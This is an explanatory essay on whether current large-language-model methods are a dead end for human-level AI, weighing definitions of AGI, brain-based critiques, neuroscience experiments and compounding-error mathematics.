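# Whether current AI research is approaching a dead end for human-level general intelligence

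## What it would mean for AI research to reach a dead end

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could learn and do nearly all the cognitive tasks that people can. Most of the effort to build one goes into a single family of methods. Engineers train a very large neural network on recorded data, much of it text, then train it further by feedback and by trial and error, and give it computing time and software tools to work with. The best-known results are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Experts disagree about whether these methods are enough to reach AGI.

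The most prominent doubter is Yann LeCun, who built the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s, won a Turing Award, and spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist before leaving to start a company, AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told a Paris audience in July 2026 that LLMs are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that 2020 to 2025 was an "age of scaling", when developers improved models mainly by making them bigger, and that the field is now back in an age of research. His remark appears in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in Transformer (an AI publication, not the network design described below). The article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

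AI systems keep improving, while some of the people who made them possible say they will not reach human-level general intelligence. Both can be true, depending on what the systems are, what counts as human-level general intelligence, and what a person means by "dead end".

### How a current system is made

The basic unit is an artificial neuron, which is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes in numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a simple function $f$:

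$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and they store what it has learned. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters. Most LLMs use a transformer, a neural network design from 2017 that can use information from earlier tokens when it processes each token (a unit of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word).

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability $p$ to the token that actually came next, its error is $-\log p$, which is zero when $p$ is 1 and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0. A procedure called backpropagation calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the error, and the training program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The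 program repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network learns grammar and geography without anyone programming them in, because they help it predict the next token.

After pretraining, a network can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. People, and increasingly other AI models, rate its answers, and developers adjust the weights towards highly rated answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks with a checkable result, such as writing a program that has to pass tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. With RL, the model also learns from the consequences of its own attempts, though mostly inside software, so the common description of LLMs as systems that only absorb what others wrote is incomplete.

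When someone uses the model, it can also spend test-time compute, meaning computing done while it answers, typically on long written reasoning in which it tries an approach, checks it and starts again. It can also use tools, such as searching the web, running code, editing files or calling other models. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should test the whole system, tools included, because the parts are hard to separate and few people use the bare model. They admit the awkward result that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Some disagreements about what "LLMs" can do arise because one side means the bare predictor and the other means the predictor plus its tools.

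While a model is in use, it can work with anything in its context, such as the conversation, documents and notes it saved earlier, but its weights stay the same, even over a year of use, unless its developers train it again.

### What came from the brain

The main idea that neural networks borrow from the brain is that learning consists of changing the strength of connections. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an algorithm that learned this way, and today's networks descend from it. Beyond that, the resemblance is limited. Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?*, a set of notes on a debate between LeCun and Adam Brown, a physicist who works on Gemini at Google, compares it to the resemblance between airplanes and birds. The notes also mention that backpropagation became workable in the 1980s once researchers gave artificial neurons graded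 outputs instead of on-or-off ones. That was arguably a step away from biology, since most real neurons fire in all-or-nothing pulses, though a graded output can be read as a firing rate. AI research has also informed neuroscience. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed an RL method called temporal difference learning in the 1980s, and Transformer recounts that researchers only later recognised the same algorithm in the brain's dopamine system.

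Developers did not give AI systems a body, a childhood, or weights that keep changing with each day's experience. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, take the success of transformers, which do not learn as people do, as a sign that AGI does not strictly need brain-like processes. The philosopher Thomas Nail thinks the missing features are what make brains intelligent. The success of transformers so far cannot settle the disagreement, because they have not reached AGI.

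### Three kinds of goal

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind define AGI by performance. They rate a system on how well it does and on how many kinds of task it does well. "Competent AGI" means performing at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and higher grades start at the 90th and 99th percentiles. They disregard how a system works and whether anyone has deployed it, but they require the ability to learn new tasks. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging", one grade below "Competent". OpenAI's charter defines AGI in more economic terms, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), an AGI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult on the kinds of test that psychologists give to people.

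François Chollet, then at Google, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that performance is the wrong thing to measure, because developers with unlimited training data can make a system as skilled as they like at any given task. When a person plays chess well, we infer intelligence because the person must have learned the game using abilities that also serve for other things. We can't infer the same about a machine that acquired its skill some other way. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, meaning how well a system handles tasks that differ from what it knows, relative to its built-in knowledge and experience. He designed the ARC puzzles to try to measure this. On this definition, a model could pass every professional exam and still have made little progress toward general intelligence. Chollet grants that performance is the right measure when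 the task, exactly as specified, is all that anyone wants done.

Other definitions include physical skill. Steve Wozniak's "coffee test" requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of LLMs, has a similar item on his list of five tests. Morris and colleagues do not require physical tasks, though they allow that a body might be necessary for some of the knowledge that cognitive tasks draw on. If the definition includes making coffee, an LLM with no robot fails automatically, but that failure does not show whether a system needs a body in order to think.

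In May 2026 The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reported three researchers' views, which show how much conclusions about AI can depend on the choice of definition. LeCun held that current LLMs are not intelligent, because intelligence means solving new problems without prior training. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the Gemini program, said that seven years earlier he would probably have called these models AGI, but that they still cannot learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, thought AGI possible within five years. LeCun and Vinyals may not disagree about anything a model does, since the abilities Vinyals lists as missing are close to what LeCun treats as the whole of intelligence.

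Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tried this more systematically, by taking the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks and checking it against several families of definition. The claim held only under the performance-based definitions. Under the economic definitions, it couldn't be judged without evidence that the systems replace labour. One author did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is more useful as an illustration than as a judgment of the systems of late 2026.

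The dispute is only partly about definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and people checked, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues also find that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions when they use the same data and the same definition.

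Some researchers would rather drop the goal of human-level general intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that human intelligence is not general. In their view, even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Hassabis had objected that such arguments confuse general with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with the time and memory people actually have, they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both may be right, since Hassabis's claim is about what is possible in principle and theirs is about practice. They propose aiming instead for a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, which is no less ambitious a goal.

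Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the shared term "AGI" gives a false impression of a shared aim, and that it lets incentives and luck determine the field's goals without anyone having to defend them. They want the field to pursue many specific goals instead. If they are right, the question of whether AI research is at a dead end has no single answer, but one can still ask whether a given method will produce a specific ability.

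### Three claims under one name

"Dead end" covers at least three claims, and different observations would test each.

| Claim | Meaning | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | The current approach will soon stop improving much, whatever anyone spends on it | Several developers spend far more, and their new models barely gain on tasks that leave room for gains | New models keep gaining on fresh tasks as spending rises |
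| Insufficiency | The approach may keep improving but will not reach AGI without some further ingredient | An ability that AGI requires stays flat over several generations of models, until someone adds the ingredient | A system made by the current approach alone meets the chosen definition |
| Replacement | Developers must abandon the approach, because little of it will be of use in whatever reaches AGI | A system with few parts in common with today's models overtakes them across a wide range of tasks | Today's models, with a part added, are the first to gain the missing ability |

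The plateau claim is the easiest to test, but two things can be mistaken for a plateau. Test scores flatten as they near 100% even if the models are still improving, and progress that slows because money or electricity runs short is not a plateau in this sense. Most of the well-known sceptics can make their case without the claim. In a 2024 podcast Chollet called LLMs a dead end for AGI, yet Afifi-Sabet writes in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* that this left plenty of room for them to become more powerful and useful.

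The insufficiency claim, that the current approach lacks some necessary ingredient, is harder to pin down because the approach keeps absorbing new ingredients. RL on checkable tasks, for example, was once an addition to pretraining. If a developer finds a way for an LLM to learn lastingly from experience, optimists will call it continued progress, while sceptics will say they were right that something was missing. The claim is therefore testable only if sceptics name the missing ingredient in advance. Someone can also accept the claim and still be optimistic about AGI. Fortune (2026) grouped Hassabis with LeCun in January, after both said at Davos that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence. But Hassabis expects that AGI could arrive within five years, so he presumably thinks that whatever is missing will be found soon.

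LeCun comes closest to the replacement claim. He told an audience in April that machines need a new approach to reach human-like intelligence, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). The Decoder reported that in his debate with Brown, he said the fundamental fault lies in how LLMs make predictions. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asked for systems that learn a model of the world from sensory input, remember, plan and reason. But the design he favours is still a neural network that learns by prediction from recorded data. It predicts a compressed description of what comes next, whereas an LLM predicts the next token itself. Even LeCun's programme is therefore less than a full replacement, because it would keep much of the machinery described above.

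People often use evidence for one of these claims as if it bore on another. The scores in *A Definition of AGI* can be misused this way. The paper divides general intelligence into ten abilities worth ten points each. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, but both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The 30-point rise refutes the plateau claim for those two years, but it doesn't refute LeCun, who wasn't claiming a plateau. The zero doesn't show that progress has stalled, since the total more than doubled. It gives some support to the insufficiency claim but none to the replacement claim, because the scores don't rule out adding a memory to existing models.

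Different kinds of evidence bear on these claims. Comparisons with the brain, mathematical proofs, and studies of children, robots, and how models handle unfamiliar cases bear mainly on the insufficiency claim. Returns to computing power and scores over time bear mainly on the plateau claim. Records of real work and expert forecasts bear on both, but less directly.

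## The argument that artificial neural networks leave out what makes brains intelligent

The philosopher Thomas Nail argued in Salon's *Artificial intelligence research may have hit a dead end*, an essay from 2021, that AI researchers copied the wrong parts of the brain. His argument runs from the physics of neurons to dreaming, and it is easier to judge as separate premises:

1. Transistors switch at a fixed voltage, but neurons have no fixed firing threshold, because their function changes over time.
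2. Chemicals called neuromodulators alter how neurons fire and connect, so most brain activity lies somewhere between "on" and "off".
3. About 95% of brain activity consists of spontaneous fluctuations, meaning activity that no outside stimulus or mental behaviour explains.
4. Electromagnetic fields from nearby neurons, and perhaps quantum events, also affect when a neuron fires.
5. Consciousness, and with it human intelligence, arises when these fluctuations synchronise, with faster rhythms nested inside slower ones.
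6. The fluctuations come from the brain's physical material, so no intelligence is independent of the matter it is made of.
7. A machine with general intelligence would therefore need a body that responds to the world, a long period of development, and something like dreams.

Nail concludes that there will be no progress toward human-level AI until researchers take the fluctuations seriously. This replacement claim follows only if the features missing from today's systems are necessary for intelligence and ordinary computers cannot supply them.

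### Thresholds, neuromodulators and the complexity of one neuron

Nail is right that neurons change their thresholds and transistors don't. But the counterpart of a neuron in an AI system is the artificial neuron, which is a calculation that many transistors carry out. Its threshold does change, because training adjusts the constant $b$, which sets how much input the artificial neuron needs to activate. Artificial networks therefore have a kind of plasticity during training. Unlike brains, they lose it when training stops, but this difference results from how developers run the systems, not from the transistors.

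Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, are harder to match. These chemicals spread widely through the brain and change how it responds over seconds to minutes. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, the neurobiologist Mac Shine could not see where to put them in an artificial network. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who heads a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, thinks algorithms can imitate their effects without the chemistry. In preliminary work, his team found that networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates. The team has also proposed that signals modelled on neuromodulators would help networks keep learning. In transformers, earlier tokens have a partly similar effect because they change how the network processes later ones, but only while they remain in the context.

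A single biological neuron is also much more complicated than an artificial one. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London tried to measure the difference by training artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex. The networks had to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the simulated neuron would fire in response to random input, and they needed five to eight layers to do this well. When the researchers removed one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Much of the complexity therefore came from that receptor's effect on the cell's branches.

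This matters for anyone who estimates the computing power needed for AGI from the size of the brain. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons is as complex as a small deep network, then comparing a model's parameters with the brain's 100 trillion connections understates the brain's complexity. But the result does not show that AGI needs that much computing power, because predicting a cell's every pulse is a stricter requirement than doing the useful work the cell contributes to. A pocket calculator multiplies correctly without imitating a person's neurons. The experiment also counts somewhat against Nail, since an artificial network did reproduce the cell's behaviour once it had enough layers. However, the cell was a simulation, so the experiment could not test physical effects that the simulation left out.

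Electromagnetic fields are one such effect. Nail cites experiments by David McCormick at Yale in 2010 and Christof Koch at Caltech in 2011, which found that firing neurons create fields strong enough to disturb the firing of their neighbours. His quantum example is weaker. One proton could in principle tip a neuron over its threshold, but that is true of anything balanced on a threshold, and it doesn't show that the brain uses such events to think. If quantum events add only unpredictability, a random number generator can add it too. The fields would matter more if they helped neurons coordinate, as the geneticist Johnjoe McFadden speculates. An accurate simulation of the brain would then have to include them, which would take more computing power but is not obviously impossible.

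### The 95% figure

Nail writes that spontaneous fluctuations make up 95% of brain activity and conscious thought the other 5%. The figure probably comes from measurements of energy use. In a 2007 review of spontaneous fluctuations in brain scans, Michael Fox and Marcus Raichle noted that performing a task usually raises neurons' energy use by less than 5% from its resting level.

This differs from Nail's claim because it compares a brain doing a set task with a brain at rest. A person resting in a scanner still remembers, plans and daydreams, much of it consciously. The 5% therefore can't be the share of conscious thought. The 95% includes this thinking, as well as energy that keeps the cells alive, so it can't all be activity without a purpose.

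The weaker claim, that much brain activity has no immediate outside cause, has good support. In Nautilus' 2019 interview *Why the Brain Is So Noisy*, Matthias Kaschube, who models brain activity at the Frankfurt Institute for Advanced Studies, said that the visual cortex produces patterns even without visual input. These are similar in structure to the patterns that real images cause, and sometimes as strong. They appear before an animal's eyes open, and some later become associated with things it sees. Even at the first stage of the visual cortex, only a small minority of connections carry signals from the eyes.

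Kaschube also described a debate over whether the fluctuations carry information that nobody can yet decode or are only biochemical noise. Activity that is mostly noise would be easy to imitate, but if it holds expectations and background knowledge, as Kaschube thinks some of it does, a machine needs another way to hold them. He complained in 2019 that deep networks had no notion of context. LLMs have since become very good at using context, but they still compute only when given input, whereas the brain is always active.

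### Adding noise and sleep to artificial networks

Nail says that brains depend on fluctuations, which crash computers. This fairly describes hardware faults, but machine learning programs deliberately use randomness at almost every stage. Training normally starts from random weights. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts them after each small random sample of the data. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that the network does not rely on any one of them. Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018) traces dropout to the randomness of real neurons, whose signals, according to Kaschube, reach the next cell perhaps half the time or less. Diffusion models, which generate images, start from pure noise and remove it step by step.

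LLMs also use randomness when they write. The network gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the program then draws a token at random with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common as it rises. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers.

A defender of Nail could reply that this noise is simple and that engineers add it where they choose, while the brain's own activity is structured and shapes the brain before birth. A few experiments have tried something closer to the brain's activity.

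Cheon, Lee and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with Random Noise for Fast and Robust Learning without Weight Transport*, imitated the spontaneous activity of a brain that has not yet received any sensory input. They started from a weakness of backpropagation as a theory of the brain. To work out how much each neuron contributed to an error, backpropagation sends the error $\delta$ backwards through the same weights $W$ that carried the signal forwards:

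$$\delta_l = (W_l^{T}\,\delta_{l+1}) \odot \phi'(o_l)$$

Here $l$ is the layer, $W_l^{T}$ is the table of forward weights with its rows and columns swapped, $o_l$ is the summed input to the layer's neurons, $\phi'$ is how sharply the neurons respond to a small change in that input, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists number by number. No known mechanism gives a real neuron information about the strengths of connections further along. A rule called feedback alignment avoids this problem by replacing $W_l^{T}$ with a fixed table of random feedback weights, $B_l$. This works because the forward weights gradually come to resemble the feedback weights, but the rule needs a lot of data and does worse than backpropagation on hard tasks.

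Cheon and colleagues first trained networks by feedback alignment on random inputs with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. The forward weights still aligned with the feedback weights, and the networks then learned real images faster. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, training on noise first raised accuracy from 50.5% to 53.6%, compared with 54.0% for backpropagation. The networks also did better on handwritten digits that were moved, rotated or resized. Training on noise after the real data did not improve the alignment.

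The experiment makes it more plausible that activity before birth prepares a brain to learn, but it is much weaker evidence that AI needs the same preparation. Backpropagation, which AI developers already use, does not have the problem that the noise solved, and in the two-layer networks it stayed slightly ahead on all five sets of images. *Target noise* (2026) describes a related benefit in training speed, which saves money but does not give networks a new ability. Networks that first learned to fit random noise then trained faster than networks with ordinary random starting weights.

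Imitating sleep has given more interesting results. Artificial networks that learn tasks one after another tend to lose the earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, added a sleep phase after each task. During sleep, the network received only noise that matched the average brightness of past images, not the images themselves. The program strengthened the connection between two neurons when the second fired after the first, and weakened it when the second fired without the first. The table gives the networks' average accuracy after learning ten classes of image, two at a time.

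| Training method | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One task after another | 19% | 19% |
| The same, with sleep after each task | 48% | 45% |
| Orthogonal weight modification, a method without sleep | 77% | 34% |
| Practising again on 0.75% of the old images | 80% | 39% |
| Practice on old images, plus sleep | 86% | 58% |
| All tasks at once | 98% | 72% |

Sleep more than doubled the accuracy without any further training on the old images, so the weights must still have held the old knowledge when the network seemed to have forgotten it. But networks that relied on sleep alone were far less accurate than networks that learned everything together, and on the digits, methods unrelated to sleep did much better. Sleep worked best when added to ordinary practice. The networks were also tiny by current standards, mostly with two hidden layers, so the result doesn't show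 that sleep would help an LLM.

A group led by Nuttida Rungratsameetaweemana at Columbia University studied how noise affects short-term memory in artificial networks. According to Choi (2025) in *Harnessing Chaos*, they built networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, which are closer to real brain tissue than most artificial networks, and added random noise during training. The noise slowed the inhibitory connections, which helped the network sustain the pattern of activity that held a memory. Chotibut (2025), a co-author, adds that the networks also trained faster. Networks of this kind have to stay active to hold a memory, but a transformer can look back at earlier tokens directly, so it probably has less to gain from the noise.

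All these experiments ran on ordinary computers, so where noise or sleep helped, software could provide the benefit. The results therefore support adding some of Nail's features to artificial networks, but they weaken his premise that the features depend on the brain's material.

### Consciousness and a workspace inside a language model

Nail relies especially on the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Georg Northoff. Dehaene has found that people sometimes notice a faint stimulus and sometimes miss the same one, and he attributes the difference to unpredictable fluctuations in neural firing. Northoff holds that a conscious artificial creature would need nested fluctuations like the brain's. Both claims are about consciousness. To apply them to intelligence, Nail needs the further premise that nothing can match human intelligence without being conscious, and he doesn't defend it. Under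 a performance-based definition of AGI, an unconscious system could in principle qualify.

Dehaene's own theory, the global neuronal workspace theory, also fits poorly with Nail's conclusion. It holds that specialised, unconscious processes do most of the brain's work, and that a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to the rest of the brain for speech, reasoning or planning. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that being conscious of something is nothing more than this, and that machines could therefore do it too. They consider how brain cells implement the workspace largely irrelevant to whether a machine can have one.

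They were commenting on Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study by Anthropic of its own model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find the concepts that the model was ready to put into words, whether or not it went on to do so. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, $h$, for each token, and every layer updates it. They measured how a slight change to $h$ at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, and averaged the effect over token positions $t$ and $t'$ in a thousand texts:

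$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Multiplying $h$ by this average and converting the result into token scores gives a list of words that the model is disposed to output, now or later. The averaging removes words that matter only in a particular text.

The concepts found this way accounted for less than 10% of the variation in any layer's activity, but the model's flexible reasoning depended on them. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, "9" and then "7" appeared among these concepts. In another test, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped its internal concept of Spanish for French. The model then said the passage was in French and named the franc as the country's old currency, but when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Suppressing the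 whole set of concepts left most basic abilities intact but impaired tasks that need several steps of reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache compare this with the division between conscious and automatic processing in people.

Nobody designed this structure, which appeared during training in a network without a body, a childhood or activity of its own between requests. At least some of the functions that Dehaene assigns to the workspace can therefore develop without the features Nail calls essential. The study does not show that Claude is conscious, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it has experiences. They also note that, unlike the brain, the model has no clearly separate specialised processors and passes information through its layers in one direction, without the loops that sustain activity in the cortex.

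Dehaene and Naccache give Nail some support by treating Claude's lack of self-sustaining activity as a key difference from the brain. Without such activity, Claude can't reproduce the patterns that distinguish a conscious resting brain from one that is asleep or under anaesthetic. They also mention that it lacks a body and an enduring memory for events. But they suggest that its successive layers, and the way it reads back its own output as it writes, may partly substitute for loops. Their commentary came out of several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of the Anthropic team, and the team changed its report partly in response. The commentary is therefore informed criticism but not an independent replication.

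Researchers still disagree about whether intelligence depends on the brain's physical material. Colin Hales, an AI researcher at the University of Melbourne, compares his field to engineers who build flight simulators and never an airplane. His objection depends on intelligence being like flight, since a simulated flight takes nobody anywhere. But a simulated calculation gives a real answer, and most of the tasks in definitions of AGI seem closer to arithmetic, because a correct proof is correct whatever produced it. Consciousness may be different, but that question is unsettled.

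### How well language models predict brain recordings

The internal activity of some language models can be used to predict the brain's responses to language, which one might not expect if artificial networks left out what makes brains intelligent. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models with recordings of brain activity from people reading or listening to the same material. For each model, the study fitted a formula that predicted the brain's response from the model's internal activity, then tested it on material not used in the fitting. For some recordings, the best models predicted nearly all the variation that could be predicted given the noise in the measurements. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain better.

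Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) and came to a much more modest conclusion. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a moment later. If researchers choose the held-back sentences at random, many sit right beside sentences used in the fitting, so a formula can predict brain activity well without any information about language. With random selection, a simple measure of closeness in time made better predictions than the language models did. With a stricter split, sentence length, sentence position and basic word meanings accounted for most of what the models predicted about one of the main sets of recordings, leaving only a small part for the models' more sophisticated processing of sentences.

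Vision research has a similar puzzle. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared networks with brain scans of three people who had looked at 720 pictures of objects. Untrained networks with random weights matched the early visual cortex at least as well as trained ones. A single pass through the training data reduced the match by 25% to 90%, depending on the learning rule, with backpropagation causing the largest drop. In a later visual area that responds to whole objects, backpropagation improved the match slightly. The sample is small and the paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, so the exact figures are tentative. But the study illustrates a general problem with such comparisons, because a network can get better at a task while becoming less similar to the brain. A model's similarity score therefore isn't good evidence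 of whether it thinks, or can think, as people do.

### Whether AI needs to copy the brain

Many AI researchers would answer Nail by saying that copying the brain is unnecessary. They usually cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use growing computing power had beaten the alternatives by a large margin. Researchers kept building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but programs that relied on search and learning later overtook the ones built this way. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Sutton thinks the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" and that researchers should build systems that can discover things for themselves (quoted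 in TechTalks, *Is AI research headed in the right direction?*).

This only partly answers Nail. Sutton objects to building in human knowledge, such as rules about chess strategy. A learning rule, a kind of noise or a sleep phase taken from the brain need not contain such knowledge, and could be the kind of general method he recommends. For example, he credits the success of image recognition to learning and to convolution, a design that applies the same small filter across a picture. Stanford HAI traces convolution to discoveries about how the visual cortex is laid out. It also traces Sutton's own method, temporal difference learning, to experiments on conditioning in animals.

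The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagreed with Sutton on other grounds. In his reply, *A Better Lesson*, he argued that the successful methods had all needed a great deal of human ingenuity. As TechTalks explains, that ingenuity had moved from writing rules to designing networks. Brooks also thought it was risky to rely on more computing power because improvements in computer chips were slowing. If he is right, AI will need better designs, and the brain is an obvious place to look for ideas.

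Stanford HAI went further in 2018, predicting that training networks from random weights was probably not a feasible path to more general, human-like intelligence, because brains owe their structure to 500 million years of evolution. LLMs start from random weights and have gone far beyond the narrow systems of 2018, so the prediction looks weaker now. It hasn't been refuted, since no system has yet reached human-like general intelligence. The essay also discussed more complex synapses as a way for networks to learn new tasks without losing old ones. That idea has held up better, because LLMs still lack lasting learning.

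Zador, Escola and many colleagues, including LeCun, restated the case for neuroscience in *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023). They argue that human thought rests on much older abilities to perceive and move, which animals share and AI systems mostly lack. They propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to interact with its surroundings as skilfully as the living one, beginning with simpler species. They agree with Nail that AI has neglected the body, but not that decades of work on neural networks went in the wrong direction. They expect researchers to extract general principles from the brain and build them into artificial systems.

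## Mathematical arguments that current methods cannot reach human-level intelligence

Comparisons with the brain leave room for doubt because nobody knows which of the brain's features are necessary for intelligence. A mathematical argument could avoid this problem by showing that a method must fail regardless of how the brain works. Critics of current methods have offered several such arguments. The mathematics is often sound, so most of the disagreement is about whether the premises describe real AI systems.

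### Compounding errors

LeCun's best-known argument of this kind starts from the fact that LLMs write one token at a time. Suppose that each token has a probability $e$ of being wrong, that errors are independent of one another, and that a single wrong token spoils the answer. An answer of $n$ tokens is then right with probability

$$P = (1-e)^n$$

If each token has an independent probability $e = 0.01$ of making the answer wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is right about 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time. For any fixed $e$ above zero, the probability of a right answer approaches zero as the answer gets longer.

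The most doubtful assumption is that an answer can never recover from a wrong token. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), which formalizes the argument, measures how far an output is from a reference answer and explicitly assumes that later tokens never reduce this distance. A model that writes down a wrong sum and then corrects it therefore still counts as having failed, even if the reader only wanted the total.

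If a model corrects a share $c$ of its errors, its error rate per token falls from $e$ to $e(1-c)$. When $e$ is 0.01 and the model corrects 90% of its errors, a 1,000-token answer is right about 37% of the time instead of 0.004%. If it corrects 99%, the answer is right about 90% of the time. The probability of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length, but much more slowly.

Outside checks can help even more. A model that writes 1,000 tokens at once and starts over whenever the result fails a check needs about 23,000 attempts on average. If it can check each 100-token passage and rewrite only those that fail, it needs fewer than three attempts per passage on average, or about 2,700 tokens in total. This assumes a perfect check, which is nearly realistic for formal proofs but not for legal arguments or business plans.

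Errors aren't independent either. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats the formula as an upper bound on success, on the grounds that one error makes the next more likely. But if $e$ is the average error rate, clustering makes flawless answers more common than the formula predicts. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers of 100 tokens each and gets 1% of all tokens wrong. About 630 answers contain an error if the errors are independent, but at most 100 do if the errors come in groups of ten within single answers.

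Some tokens also matter much more than others. The second half of a long word is nearly certain once the model has written the first half, but the choice of method can decide whether the whole answer is right. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong et al., 2025) argues that reliability depends on the number $k$ of these decisive tokens, not on the total number of tokens $n$. If $k$ grows only with the logarithm of $n$, the success rate falls as a power of $n$, much more slowly than exponentially. If $k$ stops growing, longer answers are no less reliable. The paper adds that models tend to make different mistakes on different attempts, so taking the most common answer from several attempts recovers much of the lost accuracy.

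This reply works less well for tasks in which every step must be correct. Moving a stack of $N$ discs from one peg to another in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves. A model that gets 5% of moves wrong and never corrects itself would solve the seven-disc puzzle about 0.15% of the time. But a short program can generate the moves for any number of discs, so a model that can write and run code avoids most of the problem.

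LeCun's argument has some experimental support. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) describes how two LLMs multiplied large numbers. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the numbers multiplied, so it should be easy. Yet the models often got that digit wrong when they wrote the whole product themselves, and did better when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits, so their own mistakes had made an easy step harder. One possible explanation is that a model can detect that its earlier digits are wrong, and then continues as if its task were to produce a wrong answer. If so, further training might teach it to use that information to catch the error.

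Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied similar mathematics to whole tasks in 2025. In his model, an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps) has a constant failure rate $\lambda$ per minute of task length, where length means the time a skilled person would need. The agent completes a task of length $t$ with probability

$$S(t) = \exp(-\lambda t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Here $T_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes half the time. The 80% horizon follows from setting $S(t)$ to 0.8:

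$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

If an agent fails at a constant rate and has a 50% horizon of ten hours, its 80% horizon would be a little over three hours and its 99% horizon less than nine minutes. Measured ratios of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon that differ clearly from 0.32 would be evidence against a constant failure rate.

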